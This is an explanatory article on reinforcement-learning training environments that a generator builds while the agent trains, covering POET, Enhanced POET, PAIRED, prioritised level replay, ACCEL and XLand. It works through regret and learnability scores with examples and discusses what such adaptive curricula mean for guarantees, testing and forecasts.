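# Training environments generated during training, and what they do to guarantees, tests and forecasts

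## What does it mean for a training process to generate its own training distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in a real or simulated world, called its environment. Usually people build the environment before they train the agent in it. In a smaller line of research, they leave part of that work to a software generator, which produces new environments while the agent trains and chooses them according to what the agent can and cannot yet do. In an early example, *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), an algorithm generated obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers while the walkers were still learning to cross earlier ones.

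When a training process generates its own environments, nobody can say beforehand exactly what the agent will practise on. Whether that matters depends on what people later need to know about the agent. Most experiments on this use small simulated worlds such as grid mazes. Developers of the largest commercial models disclose little about their training environments, so claims about those models are largely inferences.

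### One maze, then a family of mazes

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns to navigate a maze. The maze is a grid of 15 by 15 tiles with a wall around the edge. The agent starts on one tile and has to find a goal on another. At each time step, it sees a five-by-five patch of tiles and the direction it is facing, then picks an action, such as turning or stepping forward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. Here the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

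The reward is a number that the environment returns to the agent. In this maze the agent earns nothing until it reaches the goal, and then it earns 1 − 0.9 × (M/T), where M is the step on which it arrived and T is the time limit. With a limit of 250 steps, arriving at step 50 earns 0.82 and arriving at step 200 earns 0.28. The return is the sum of all rewards in one attempt, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ:

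return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Dennis and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.995, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 61 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return.

Such a maze is formally a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), written ⟨A, O, S, 𝒯, I, R, γ⟩. A is the set of actions, O the set of observations and S the set of maze states. The transition function 𝒯 determines how an action changes the state, the observation function I determines how much of the state the agent sees, R is the reward function and γ is the discount factor.

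An agent that practises on a single maze can simply memorise the route. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a doctoral thesis, describes this tendency to overfit as one of the main obstacles to agents that cope with new situations. The usual remedy is to train on a whole family of mazes, in which the start, the goal and the walls can lie anywhere. Dennis and colleagues express the family by adding one ingredient to the list, a set Θ of free parameters:

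ℳ = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, 𝒯, I, R, γ⟩

An underspecified POMDP is a POMDP with some parameters left free, such as the layout of a maze or the friction coefficients in a physics task. Setting these parameters to a value θ gives an ordinary POMDP, ℳ_θ, called a level, so each maze layout is one level. The free parameters may also change from step to step, as with the outside forces pushing on a simulated robot.

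Even the small maze has more than 10⁴⁷ possible layouts, because the generator in these experiments could place up to 50 walls on the 169 tiles inside the border. Any agent will see only a tiny fraction of them, so someone or something has to choose which ones.

### Three ways to supply the experience

The simplest source of training data is a fixed dataset, such as the labelled photographs used to train image classifiers. The dataset determines the training distribution, meaning how often each item appears. Anyone with access can examine the dataset before training starts, and it will not change over time.

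Domain randomisation replaces the file with a procedure that draws a level at random for every attempt. The draw doesn't depend on what the agent can do, and it usually gives every parameter setting equal probability. Nobody can list the mazes in advance, but the procedure fully specifies their probability distribution. However, randomly placed walls seldom form anything like a real maze. When Dennis and colleagues tested agents on two difficult hand-designed layouts, those trained by domain randomisation solved neither in any trial.

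The remaining way is a generator that responds to the agent's current policy. Dennis and colleagues describe it with a function that they call an environment policy:

Λ: Π → Δ(Θᵀ)

Λ maps each policy in the set Π of possible policies to a probability distribution over parameter settings (the superscript T allows for settings that change over the T steps of an attempt). In domain randomisation, Λ is constant and gives the same uniform distribution for every policy. The training distribution is self-generated when Λ is not constant. Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the problem of choosing such a Λ so that the levels help the agent learn.

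Many later papers describe this arrangement as a game between a "teacher" that picks levels to maximise some score and a "student" that learns on them. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025), for instance, treats domain randomisation as a teacher that gives every level the same score. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) applies the framework beyond mazes, to environments written as program code.

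In reinforcement learning, the agent's experience shifts even when the levels do not, since a better policy reaches parts of the maze that a worse one never saw. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the distribution over levels from the distribution over situations the agent meets inside them. Domain randomisation changes only the second, and both change only when the generator responds to the agent. The generator can do this without creating new levels in response to the agent. Prioritised level replay, a widely used method, draws new levels without regard to the agent, stores the useful ones and replays them according to scores that depend on the agent's performance. The replay alone is enough to make the training distribution depend on the agent.

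### The loop, in three rounds

Obando-Ceron and colleagues write the process as a pair of updates. With small changes of notation, round k looks like this:

- The agent plays with policy π_k on levels drawn from p_k, which yields a batch of experience D_k.
- π_{k+1} = Update(π_k, D_k)
- p_{k+1} = Curriculum(p_k, H_{k+1})

H is the record of training so far, made up of returns, successes and replay scores. The policy in one round shapes the record, the record shapes the levels of the next round, and those levels shape the next policy. Since the record includes lucky and unlucky attempts, luck also affects the training distribution.

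Suppose a generator stores two types of maze, corridors and rooms, each starting with an easy version labelled "1". It scores each type by learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate. The score is zero for mazes the agent always or never solves and highest for mazes it solves half the time. Each round, the generator trains the agent on the top-scoring type, then adds a harder version of that type to its store. Suppose also that a round of training raises the agent's success rate to 0.9 on the mazes it trained on, gives it a success rate of 0.4 on the next harder version, and doesn't change its success rate on the other type.

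Two runs start with identical agents, whose true success rate is 0.2 on both corridors and rooms. The generator first estimates each rate from ten attempts. By chance, the agent solves three corridors and one room in run A, and one corridor and three rooms in run B. All later estimates are exact.

| Round | Scores in run A | Run A trains on | Scores in run B | Run B trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
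| 1 | corridors-1: 0.21; rooms-1: 0.09 | corridors-1 | corridors-1: 0.09; rooms-1: 0.21 | rooms-1 |
| 2 | corridors-1: 0.09; corridors-2: 0.24; rooms-1: 0.16 | corridors-2 | rooms-1: 0.09; rooms-2: 0.24; corridors-1: 0.16 | rooms-2 |
| 3 | corridors-2: 0.09; corridors-3: 0.24; rooms-1: 0.16 | corridors-3 | rooms-2: 0.09; rooms-3: 0.24; corridors-1: 0.16 | rooms-3 |

After three rounds, the two agents have trained on no type of maze in common, even though they ran the same code and differed only in a few lucky attempts at the start. Domain randomisation would have given both agents half corridors and half rooms throughout.

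The example is deliberately extreme. A generator that sampled in proportion to the scores would have given run A 70 per cent corridors in the first round, and run B 30 per cent. The split also lasts only while the generator keeps producing harder versions. If corridors stopped at version 3, rooms would have the highest score in round 4 and run A would switch to them. So in a small, closed family of levels the runs may differ mainly in the order of their levels, but in a very large one they may never converge.

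An adaptive method can produce nearly the same curriculum on every run or very different ones. *Self-Paced Context Evaluation for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared the curricula that one such method, SPACE, produced under different random seeds, which fix a run's chance events. On PointMass, a simple steering task, every seed's curriculum had a correlation of at least 98.9 per cent with the average curriculum. On AntGoal, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a goal, the correlations ranged from 14.1 to 52.4 per cent. A variant of SPACE stayed consistent on AntGoal too, so the spread depends on the algorithm as well as the task. The AntGoal curricula all did far better than a plain fixed rotation, so the variation did no obvious harm, but good scores do not show that the agents learned the same things.

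Changing how the agent learns also changes the levels it trains on. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained agents on two-dimensional physics puzzles, keeping the replay rule fixed and changing only how the agent's network learned, mainly by capping the size of its weights. The scores used to select levels for replay fell and attempts became shorter, though the replayed levels contained roughly as many shapes and joints as before. The evidence comes from one environment and one learning algorithm, with five seeds per condition, but it suggests that the training distribution depends on both the agent and the generator, and so can't be determined from the generator's code alone.

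### Regret and minimax regret

Learnability is one score that a generator can use. The other main one, and the one with a theory behind it, is regret: the best return that any policy could get on a level, minus the return that the agent gets there. Writing U(π, θ) for the expected return of policy π on level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = max_{π′} U(π′, θ) − U(π, θ)

In a maze where the best route takes 25 of the 250 available steps, the best policy earns 0.91. An agent that wanders for 150 steps before reaching the goal earns 0.46, so its regret is 0.45 (ignoring the discount). If a wall seals off the goal, the best policy and the agent both earn nothing, and regret is zero. Regret is also zero on a maze the agent has mastered. High regret therefore marks levels that are solvable but that the agent doesn't yet solve well, which is why PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues, trains its generator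 to produce high-regret levels.

The minimax-regret policy keeps its largest regret, over all levels, as small as possible:

π* ∈ argmin_π max_θ Regret(π, θ)

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) presents the same expression as a two-player game in which the generator chooses θ to raise regret and the agent chooses π to lower it.

Minimax regret comes from decision theory, where Leonard Savage proposed it for choices under ignorance. It can select a different policy from more obvious rules. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five levels. One policy scores 75 on every level. Five others each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, and each fails on a different level. Averaging over levels, as domain randomisation does, ranks these five above the first policy, 80 to 75. But each of the five has a worst regret of 100, while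 the first policy's is 25, so minimax regret selects the first policy.

Maximising the worst-case score has a different flaw, which is that it can give up a large gain to avoid a small loss. Suppose one policy scores 0 on both of two levels, while another scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second. The worst-case rule selects the policy that always scores 0, because its lowest score is higher. Minimax regret selects the other policy, because its worst regret is 1, compared with 100 for the policy that always scores 0.

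In practice, nobody knows the best policy for a new maze, so systems estimate regret. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues describe one estimate that replaces the best possible return with the highest return seen so far on the level. The generator then relies on estimates drawn from the agent's own history, and these can be misleading. Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that, in their hardest physics puzzles, the replay rule kept giving high priority to levels that the agent rarely solved and that had low learnability.

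### Four things "unpredictable" can mean

People often call self-generated training unpredictable, and the word covers several different facts.

It can mean that nobody can list the levels beforehand. This is true of the mazes above, but also of domain randomisation, where it causes little trouble because the procedure for generating levels is public and anyone can draw a million sample mazes before training begins.

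When a training process generates its own training distribution, the levels can differ between runs, as in the toy example and on AntGoal. Repeating the run and comparing the results would measure the difference. Doing so takes little compute for a grid maze but may be infeasible for a very expensive training run.

A third meaning is that the distribution of levels changes during a run. In the PAIRED experiments, the mazes began with few walls and short routes and grew more complex as training went on, while under domain randomisation the number of walls and the route lengths stayed within a fixed range. When the distribution changes, an early sample of levels is of little use for predicting later ones. The changes can still be repeatable, as the near-identical PointMass curricula show.

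Finally, a training distribution may be unknown only because nobody has examined it. This can happen with a fixed dataset too. A generator's output, however erratic, can be stored and examined later, but researchers usually report only summary statistics. Obando-Ceron and colleagues, for example, counted shapes, joints and thrusters and measured the length of attempts. These statistics would show a drift towards larger puzzles but could miss a change in what the puzzles teach.

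### Guarantees, test coverage and forecasts

These meanings matter unequally for the three practical questions that self-generated training raises.

Standard results in learning theory about an agent's behaviour on unseen levels assume that training and test cases come from the same fixed distribution. A generator that adapts to the agent violates this assumption by design. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. If the generator keeps producing icy roads because the car does badly on them, the car may learn to drive as though ice were common and go very slowly in fair weather. Minimax regret can provide a guarantee about the worst level instead of the average one, but only if the game between generator and agent reaches an equilibrium.

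Tests may miss some of what an agent has learned when its training distribution changes during training. With domain randomisation, testers can draw test mazes from the same distribution as the training mazes, and the average score estimates performance across that whole distribution. When the distribution changes, there is no single one to sample from, so someone has to choose the tests. A tester who knew only the toy generator's code and tested the final agents only on corridors would call run A a success and run B a failure.

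Forecasts of what an agent will be able to do, and when, matter most where a developer has committed to extra safeguards once a model reaches some dangerous level of ability. The natural method is to extrapolate a trend from earlier runs or from the first part of the current one. Obando-Ceron and colleagues offer a small warning about this. They extended training on their simplest puzzles from two billion to five billion steps, keeping the replay rule the same. The ordinary agent's return declined after two billion steps, while the agent with the altered learning method kept improving. A forecaster who knew the curriculum rule and had seen only the ordinary agent's first two billion steps would have had little reason to expect either result.

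## How do evolutionary and adversarial generators choose the next level?

Most of the rules that generators now use to pick levels derive from a few algorithms published between 2019 and 2022. Evolutionary methods randomly change existing levels and keep the promising ones. Adversarial methods reward a generator for finding levels that expose the agent's weaknesses. The experiments that introduced these methods used simulated walkers, mazes and racing cars, and they matter today mainly because researchers still build on their techniques. In their 2026 physics-puzzle experiments, for example, Obando-Ceron and colleagues selected levels with a replay rule from this period.

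### POET: mutate, filter, train, transfer

POET keeps a list of pairs, each made up of one obstacle course and one neural network that controls a walker on that course. The walker is a two-dimensional body on two legs, with a motor at each hip and knee. Its network receives 24 numbers, ten of which are distance readings of the terrain, and outputs four motor commands. At each time step the walker earns

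130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

so it gains by advancing and loses a little by tilting or straining. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. Wang and colleagues count a course as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

A short list of numbers sets each course's ranges of stump heights and gap widths, the height and number of its steps, and the roughness of its ground. A random seed then determines the exact layout. The first course is flat, and the first walker has random weights.

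POET makes new courses from existing ones whose walkers score at least 200, which usually means the walker can reach the end. It copies these parent courses and randomly changes some of their numbers, for example by shifting a limit on stump height by 0.2 or on gap width by 0.4. Each round produces 512 new courses, and each starts with a copy of its parent's walker. POET tests that walker on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 or above 300, which removes courses that are too hard or too easy for the current walkers.

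POET then ranks the surviving children by novelty, which is the average distance between a child's list of numbers and the lists of the five most similar courses, including retired ones. This follows the paper's supplement, but in the description of the experiments, POET prefers the lowest-scoring children when too many pass the filter. Before admitting a child, POET also tries the other walkers on it and applies the filter again, because the course may be trivial for one of them. In these experiments POET keeps at most 20 pairs and removes the oldest to make room.

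Meanwhile every walker trains on its own course. The training method, called evolution strategies, makes 512 slightly altered copies of the network, scores each copy, and shifts the weights towards the alterations that scored well.

POET also periodically tests each walker on the other walkers' courses, both before and after a single training step there. If a walker beats the one already paired with a course, POET replaces the paired walker with a copy of the better one.

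Wang and colleagues traced one case in which this transfer improved a walker's gait. On the flat course, the walker had learned to move forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, POET created a variant of that course with small stumps and began training a copy of the walker on it. The copy often stumbled, but over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET transferred it back to the flat course, where it developed a faster, upright gait and eventually scored 349. The original crouching gait reached only 309 with the same amount of training, and a further 3,000 iterations on flat ground without transfer did not change it substantially.

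In three full runs, each with about 19,000 replacement attempts, roughly half of the attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues then repeated the three runs with transfer disabled, and POET solved no courses in the hardest category.

### Training directly on the hardest courses

POET's walkers reached difficult courses by a roundabout path, so Wang and colleagues tested whether training directly on those courses would also work. They trained new walkers from scratch on five courses that POET had created and solved, using the same training method. They made five attempts at each course, each lasting up to 16,000 steps. The best scores on the five courses ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, far below the 230 needed for success. The new walkers typically moved forward and then stopped in front of a difficult obstacle, since standing still avoids the 100-point penalty for falling.

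In a second control, the walker trained on a hand-built curriculum that started on flat ground. With each new course, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or rose by one notch, until the settings matched the target course. The walker moved to the next course whenever it scored 200. Wang and colleagues sorted the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps of at least 2.4, gaps of at least 6.0 and roughness of at least 4.5. The standard benchmark's values are 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. The hand-built curriculum could often solve courses that met one condition, but it fell short on those that met two or three. POET took an average of 638 iterations to solve a course that met one condition and 2,178 to solve one that met all three.

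The comparison favours POET in two ways. The targets were courses that POET had already solved, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. The hand-built curriculum received only as many training steps as POET had spent along the target's line of ancestors, while POET was training up to 20 walkers at once, over about ten days on 256 processor cores. The controls therefore show that a branching search can find routes to difficult skills that direct training and a single curriculum of steadily increasing difficulty both miss, but not that POET is an efficient way to solve a particular course.

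### Enhanced POET and its count of new environments

The original algorithm measured novelty with numbers hand-picked for obstacle courses, so every new kind of environment would have needed its own measure. Its courses could also contain only a few types of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) addressed both limits, made transfer stricter and proposed a way to measure progress.

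The new measure of novelty depends on how a course ranks the walkers. A walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there, but it may come first among tall stumps. A course that reorders the walkers probably poses a new kind of problem. To compute the measure, the algorithm:

- runs all current and retired walkers on the course;
- limits the scores to a fixed range, so that all outright failures count alike and so do all easy successes;
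- replaces the scores with ranks, scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5;
- takes the straight-line distance between the rank lists of two courses.

With three walkers, for example, a flat course might give the ranks (−0.5, 0, 0.5) and a stumpy one (0.5, 0, −0.5), and the distance between them is √2. A third course that ranked the walkers in the same order as the flat one would be at distance zero from it, however different it looked. A course can be novel to one population of walkers and familiar to another, so the generator's choices depend more closely on the agents it is training. On the original type of course, training with the new measure took about 82 per cent more computation than training with the hand-designed one to reach the same diversity and difficulty.

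A stricter transfer rule saved some of that computation. To replace a course's existing walker, a newcomer now had to beat the best of that walker's last five scores, both before and after a training step on the course. Only about 22 per cent of replacement attempts succeeded, down from about 50 per cent, yet POET created and solved equally difficult courses with about 80 per cent of the computation it had used before. Many of the earlier replacements probably resulted from noisy scores.

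Wang and colleagues generated the terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Mutations change the network's weights and can add nodes and connections, so early courses are often flat or gently sloping, and later ones can become very irregular.

The accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS) measures progress. A new course counts if it is neither too hard nor too easy when tested against every walker the run has produced so far, and if some walker eventually solves it. These conditions exclude impossible courses and trivial variations.

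In five runs of each version, the original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's rose almost linearly over 60,000, slowing slightly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the original's plateau to its limited stock of obstacles, and Enhanced POET's slowdown to harder courses that take longer to solve. Because the two versions differed in both algorithm and terrain, the comparison can't separate their effects. Wang and colleagues also expect that even Enhanced POET would eventually stop finding new courses, because this walker can physically cross only so many kinds of ground.

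ANNECS measures how long a run keeps producing new challenges for its own walkers. It doesn't record what those challenges are, so two runs could have the same count and very different courses.

Wang and colleagues also repeated the direct-training test on 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs. As before, these were courses that POET had solved. They added a second training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and a smoother curriculum that raised the terrain from flat to full height in steps of 2 per cent. Direct training and the curriculum both solved some of the early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones, and direct training solved none of the late courses.

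### PAIRED: a generator that learns what to build

A POET run ends with a collection of specialists, each adapted mainly to its own course. Dennis and colleagues wanted a single policy that could cope with mazes it had never seen. They also objected that POET spends a lot of computation testing and discarding courses, using score limits set by hand. In their method, PAIRED, the generator is a neural network that learns which levels to build.

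Training involves three networks. The protagonist is the agent that the developers want to train. The antagonist is a second agent that attempts the same mazes. The adversary builds the mazes and receives a reward when the antagonist does better than the protagonist.

Each round begins with an empty grid. The adversary observes the whole grid, the current step and some fresh random numbers. It first places the agent, then the goal, then one wall block at a time. Both agents attempt the finished maze several times, and the algorithm estimates the protagonist's regret as

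estimated regret = (antagonist's best return) − (protagonist's mean return)

Suppose the antagonist earns 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6 in three attempts, and the protagonist earns 0, 0.4 and 0.2. The estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The algorithm then updates the adversary and the antagonist to increase the estimate, and the protagonist to reduce it, before the next round.

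The antagonist substitutes for the unknown best policy, and its best attempt is usually closer to that policy than its average. Dennis and colleagues found that comparing the antagonist's best return with the protagonist's mean return also made the adversary's reward less noisy.

Because the maze reward falls with the time taken, the adversary has a reason to begin with easy mazes. Suppose the protagonist always fails two mazes, and the antagonist solves one in 25 steps and the other in 125. With a limit of 250 steps, the antagonist earns 0.91 in the first and 0.55 in the second, so the first gives the adversary more reward. The adversary therefore does best by choosing the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the reward disappears and the adversary has to find a harder one.

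### Three mazes and three generators

A simple example shows how PAIRED's choices differ from those of domain randomisation and of a minimax adversary, which has no antagonist to compare with and simply tries to make the protagonist's return as low as possible. Suppose there are only three mazes:

| Maze | Antagonist's return | Protagonist's return | Chance under domain randomisation | Reward to a minimax adversary | Reward to PAIRED's adversary |
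|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1/3 | −0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/3 | −0.2 | **0.6** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | **0** | 0 |

Domain randomisation samples the three mazes equally, so the protagonist spends a third of its attempts on maze A, which it has already mastered, and another third on maze C, where it gets no reward.

The minimax adversary chooses maze C because the protagonist's return is lowest there. If a wall seals off the goal, the protagonist's return is zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing from its attempts. Maze C will remain the adversary's best choice in every later round.

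PAIRED favours maze B, where the antagonist's higher return shows that a better result is possible. If training raises the protagonist's return on B to 0.8, the estimated regret falls to zero and the adversary has to find a different maze. A filter like POET's would also select maze B with limits of, say, 0.1 and 0.85, but someone would have to choose those limits.

We cannot tell from the returns in maze C whether the goal is out of reach or the maze is solvable but still too difficult for both agents. PAIRED gives the maze a score of zero in either case, even though the protagonist's true regret could be large if the maze is solvable. The adversary is rewarded for proposing such a maze only once the antagonist has learned to solve it.

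### What the PAIRED experiments found

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, a minimax adversary and a version of minimax that used populations of agents and adversaries. They did not compare PAIRED with POET directly because many parts of POET are specific to the walker. The population version of minimax was their closest approximation. Only PAIRED's agents solved mazes with longer and longer routes as training continued.

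Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents, without further training, on six layouts. They trained five agents with each method, each from a different random seed, and gave each agent ten trials per layout. All the methods transferred well to two simple layouts that varied the number of wall blocks, although minimax was noticeably weaker on one. The gap widened on harder layouts. On the Labyrinth layout, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of trials and minimax agents in 10 per cent. On Maze, PAIRED agents reached it in 18 per cent of trials and minimax agents in none. Domain randomisation failed on both.

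PAIRED was clearly ahead, but its agents still failed most trials on both layouts. They succeeded in 20 of 50 trials on the first and 9 of 50 on the second, and those trials come from only five trained agents.

A second experiment used a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, and let the adversary push on its joints. Dennis and colleagues first capped the adversary's strength at a tenth of the robot's, then raised the cap over 300 iterations until the two were equal. After that, the minimax adversary could make the task impossible, the same problem as in maze C, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible without anyone tuning its strength, and the agents it trained coped better when the robot's mass and friction changed.

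### Prioritised level replay

PAIRED's adversary learns through gradual weight updates, so it can be slow to respond when the agents change. Prioritised level replay (PLR), the store-and-replay method from the previous section, does not train a generator and takes its new levels from a random source.

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes how PLR chooses the next level. PLR stores the K levels with the highest scores so far. Before each attempt, it randomly decides whether to use a new level or a stored one, and it favours high-scoring levels when choosing from the store. After the attempt, it recalculates the level's score and updates the store. In the original version, the agent trains on both new and stored levels.

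Jiang and colleagues changed PLR so that the agent learns only from replayed levels, and they call this version robust PLR. The agent still plays new levels, but only so that the algorithm can score them. With a replay probability of one half, about 500 of every 1,000 attempts would be used to find levels and the other 500 to train the agent. Jiang and colleagues discard half the training data because training on randomly drawn levels pulls the policy towards doing well on unstructured mazes, which weakens a theoretical guarantee about worst-case regret.

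In the maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method for 250 million steps. Robust PLR did significantly better across the test mazes than both domain randomisation and original PLR after the same number of weight updates. That comparison doesn't count the attempts that robust PLR uses only for scoring. Long before the end of training, both versions of PLR outperformed PAIRED agents that had trained for 3 billion steps. The robust PLR agent learned roughly to follow the wall on its right, a familiar strategy for mazes.

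The stored mazes also became complex, with many walls and long routes, in a fraction of the updates that PAIRED needed. A few of the many thousands of random layouts happen to resemble real mazes, and the method selects them by their scores.

The second test was a car-racing game in which agents see the track as an image. The generator drew each track as a smooth closed curve through up to 12 points. After 5 million steps of training, Jiang and colleagues tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too intricate to draw with 12 points. Robust PLR, with a replay probability of one half, significantly outperformed original PLR even though it trained on half as much driving and made half as many updates. It also beat the best previously published agent for the game, which had trained for more than 400 times as many steps.

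Domain randomisation did moderately well here. The car earns reward all along the track, which makes learning easier than in a maze, and random curves sometimes include the hairpins found on real circuits. PAIRED did poorly. Its adversary found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist better than the protagonist, the tracks became simpler over time, and the protagonist drove badly even on easy ones. A large performance gap between two agents can come from their quirks rather than from a useful challenge. Jiang and colleagues also tried using PAIRED's adversary to generate new levels for robust PLR, and called the combination REPAIRED. It did much better than plain PAIRED but still worse than domain randomisation on the racing circuits.

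Replay can only select from levels the random source provides. Jiang and colleagues point out that random search may fail in larger and more complicated environments, where useful levels could be too rare to find by chance.

### How to score a level with a single agent

PLR has no antagonist, so it must score levels from the agent's own record. It uses the agent's value function V(s), a part of its network that predicts the return it will earn from the current situation s. The original PLR scored a level by the average size of the errors in these predictions. Jiang and colleagues replaced this score with two estimates that come closer to regret.

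Positive value loss is large when the agent does better than it predicted. The error at step t is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at that step and γ is the discount factor. The score adds up the current and later errors, counts negative totals as zero and averages over the T steps of the attempt:

positive value loss = (1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 )

The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors receive.

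Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the predictions with the highest return the agent has ever earned on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

For example, suppose an agent predicts returns of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 over a three-step attempt, then earns 0.8 at the end. With γ and λ both set to 1, the inner sum at each step is the final return minus the prediction, or 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. Positive value loss is the average of these, 0.37. If the agent's best earlier return was 0.9, MaxMC uses that in place of 0.8 and averages 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 to get 0.47.

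If the agent then makes the same predictions but fails and earns nothing, all three differences are negative, so positive value loss drops to zero. MaxMC is still 0.47 because it still uses the return from the earlier success. Jiang and colleagues explain that positive value loss is biased by its dependence on the agent's current policy, which may be poor, and that MaxMC removes some of this bias.

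Learnability, the p(1−p) score from the corridors-and-rooms example, depends only on the agent's success rate, p. Samvelyan describes a method that uses the same formula to choose opponents in two-player games. If x is the probability that the agent beats an opponent, weighting opponents by x(1−x) favours those about as strong as the agent, whereas weighting them by a power of (1−x) favours the strongest.

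Suppose the protagonist solves maze B in one of every four attempts and earns 0.8 each time it does, which gives its average return of 0.2. The maze's learnability is then 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. For environments that give frequent rewards, Jiang and colleagues use a simpler form of MaxMC, which subtracts only the prediction at the start of the level. If that prediction matches the average return, maze B scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, the same as PAIRED's estimate. Mazes A and C score zero on both learnability and the simpler MaxMC, provided the agent always earns 0.9 in A and predicts its returns correctly.

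The scores no longer agree if the protagonist earns 0.2 in maze B because it is slow. Suppose it reaches the goal every time but takes 222 of the 250 steps, while the antagonist needs only 56. PAIRED's estimate is still 0.6, but learnability is now zero because the protagonist never fails. The simpler form of MaxMC is also zero, because the protagonist expects to earn 0.2 and has never earned more. Nothing in the protagonist's own record shows that a faster route exists, so a generator using learnability or this form of MaxMC would treat maze B as if the protagonist had nothing left to learn there.

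### ACCEL: editing the levels that score well

Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels) in 2022. It combines robust PLR's store of levels with POET-style mutation. Like robust PLR, it replays a level with high estimated regret and trains the agent on it. It then makes a few small random edits to a replayed level, such as adding or removing walls in a maze. The agent plays the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL adds the level to the store if its estimated regret is high enough.

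A small change to a hard but solvable maze often produces another, so ACCEL depends less on lucky random draws than replay alone does. It can start with very simple levels and make them more complex over many rounds of editing. Unlike POET, it trains one agent on all its levels and uses estimated regret instead of fixed score limits.

Editing also changes how the training distribution depends on the agent. In PLR, the agent's performance affects only which random levels are replayed and how often. In ACCEL and POET, a level can descend from many earlier levels, each kept because of what an agent could do at the time. A different result for an early level could have prevented all of its descendants from being generated.

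## How do XLand and Genie-style world models supply training worlds?

A generator can only choose among the levels its environment can express. Wang and colleagues believe the original POET's count of new courses levelled off because the algorithm had only a few types of obstacle to combine. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has tried two ways to supply many more levels. In XLand, a program assembles tasks from terrains, objects, goals and other players. In the Genie series of world models, a neural network trained on video generates the environment frame by frame as someone moves through it.

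### XLand: tasks assembled from parts

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each XLand task from a world, a game and a set of other players. The world is a walled area of tiles at different heights, some connected by ramps, with movable objects such as purple spheres and yellow pyramids. A physics engine simulates how the objects roll and fall. Each player carries a gadget that can either freeze an object for five seconds or remove an object or another player for three seconds.

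Each player has a goal, which the program builds from simple relations that are true or false at any moment, such as "I am holding a purple sphere" or "my opponent can see me". A goal can require several relations at once and can offer alternatives. The player receives a reward of 1 for each time step in which its goal holds and 0 otherwise. An attempt lasts 900 steps, or about two minutes. In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of sight.

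These parts combine into an enormous number of tasks. Stooke and colleagues estimate that a grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ usable terrains. With about 200 relations, and goals that offer three alternatives of three relations each, there are more than 10³⁷ different two-player games. The other players add variety too, because an opponent that attacks the agent creates a different task from one that ignores it.

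Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard to teach a particular agent anything. The generator therefore proposes tasks and tests each one before the agent trains on it. The current agent plays the task ten times, and so does a control policy that picks actions at random. The task passes if:

- the agent seldom earns a high score on it;
- the agent nearly always beats the control policy by some margin;
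- the control policy scores poorly on average.

Each condition has numerical thresholds. If we combine some of Stooke and colleagues' example values, a task passes only if the agent earns at most 450 and beats the control policy by more than 2 in each of its ten attempts, and the control policy averages less than 5. Suppose the control policy earns about 1 on each of three tasks. The filter rejects the first task as too easy because the agent earns 600. It accepts the second, on which the agent earns between 30 and 200. It rejects the third as too hard because the agent earns 100 in eight attempts but nothing in the other two.

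A learnability score would have kept the third task, because the agent solves it only some of the time. The XLand filter is stricter and rejects any task on which the agent does no better than random play, even if the task is solvable. A new agent does no better than random play on most tasks, so Stooke and colleagues gave the early agents a modified reward to get training started. Once an agent had satisfied its goal, it earned its next reward by undoing the goal, then by satisfying it again, and so on, which encouraged it to explore.

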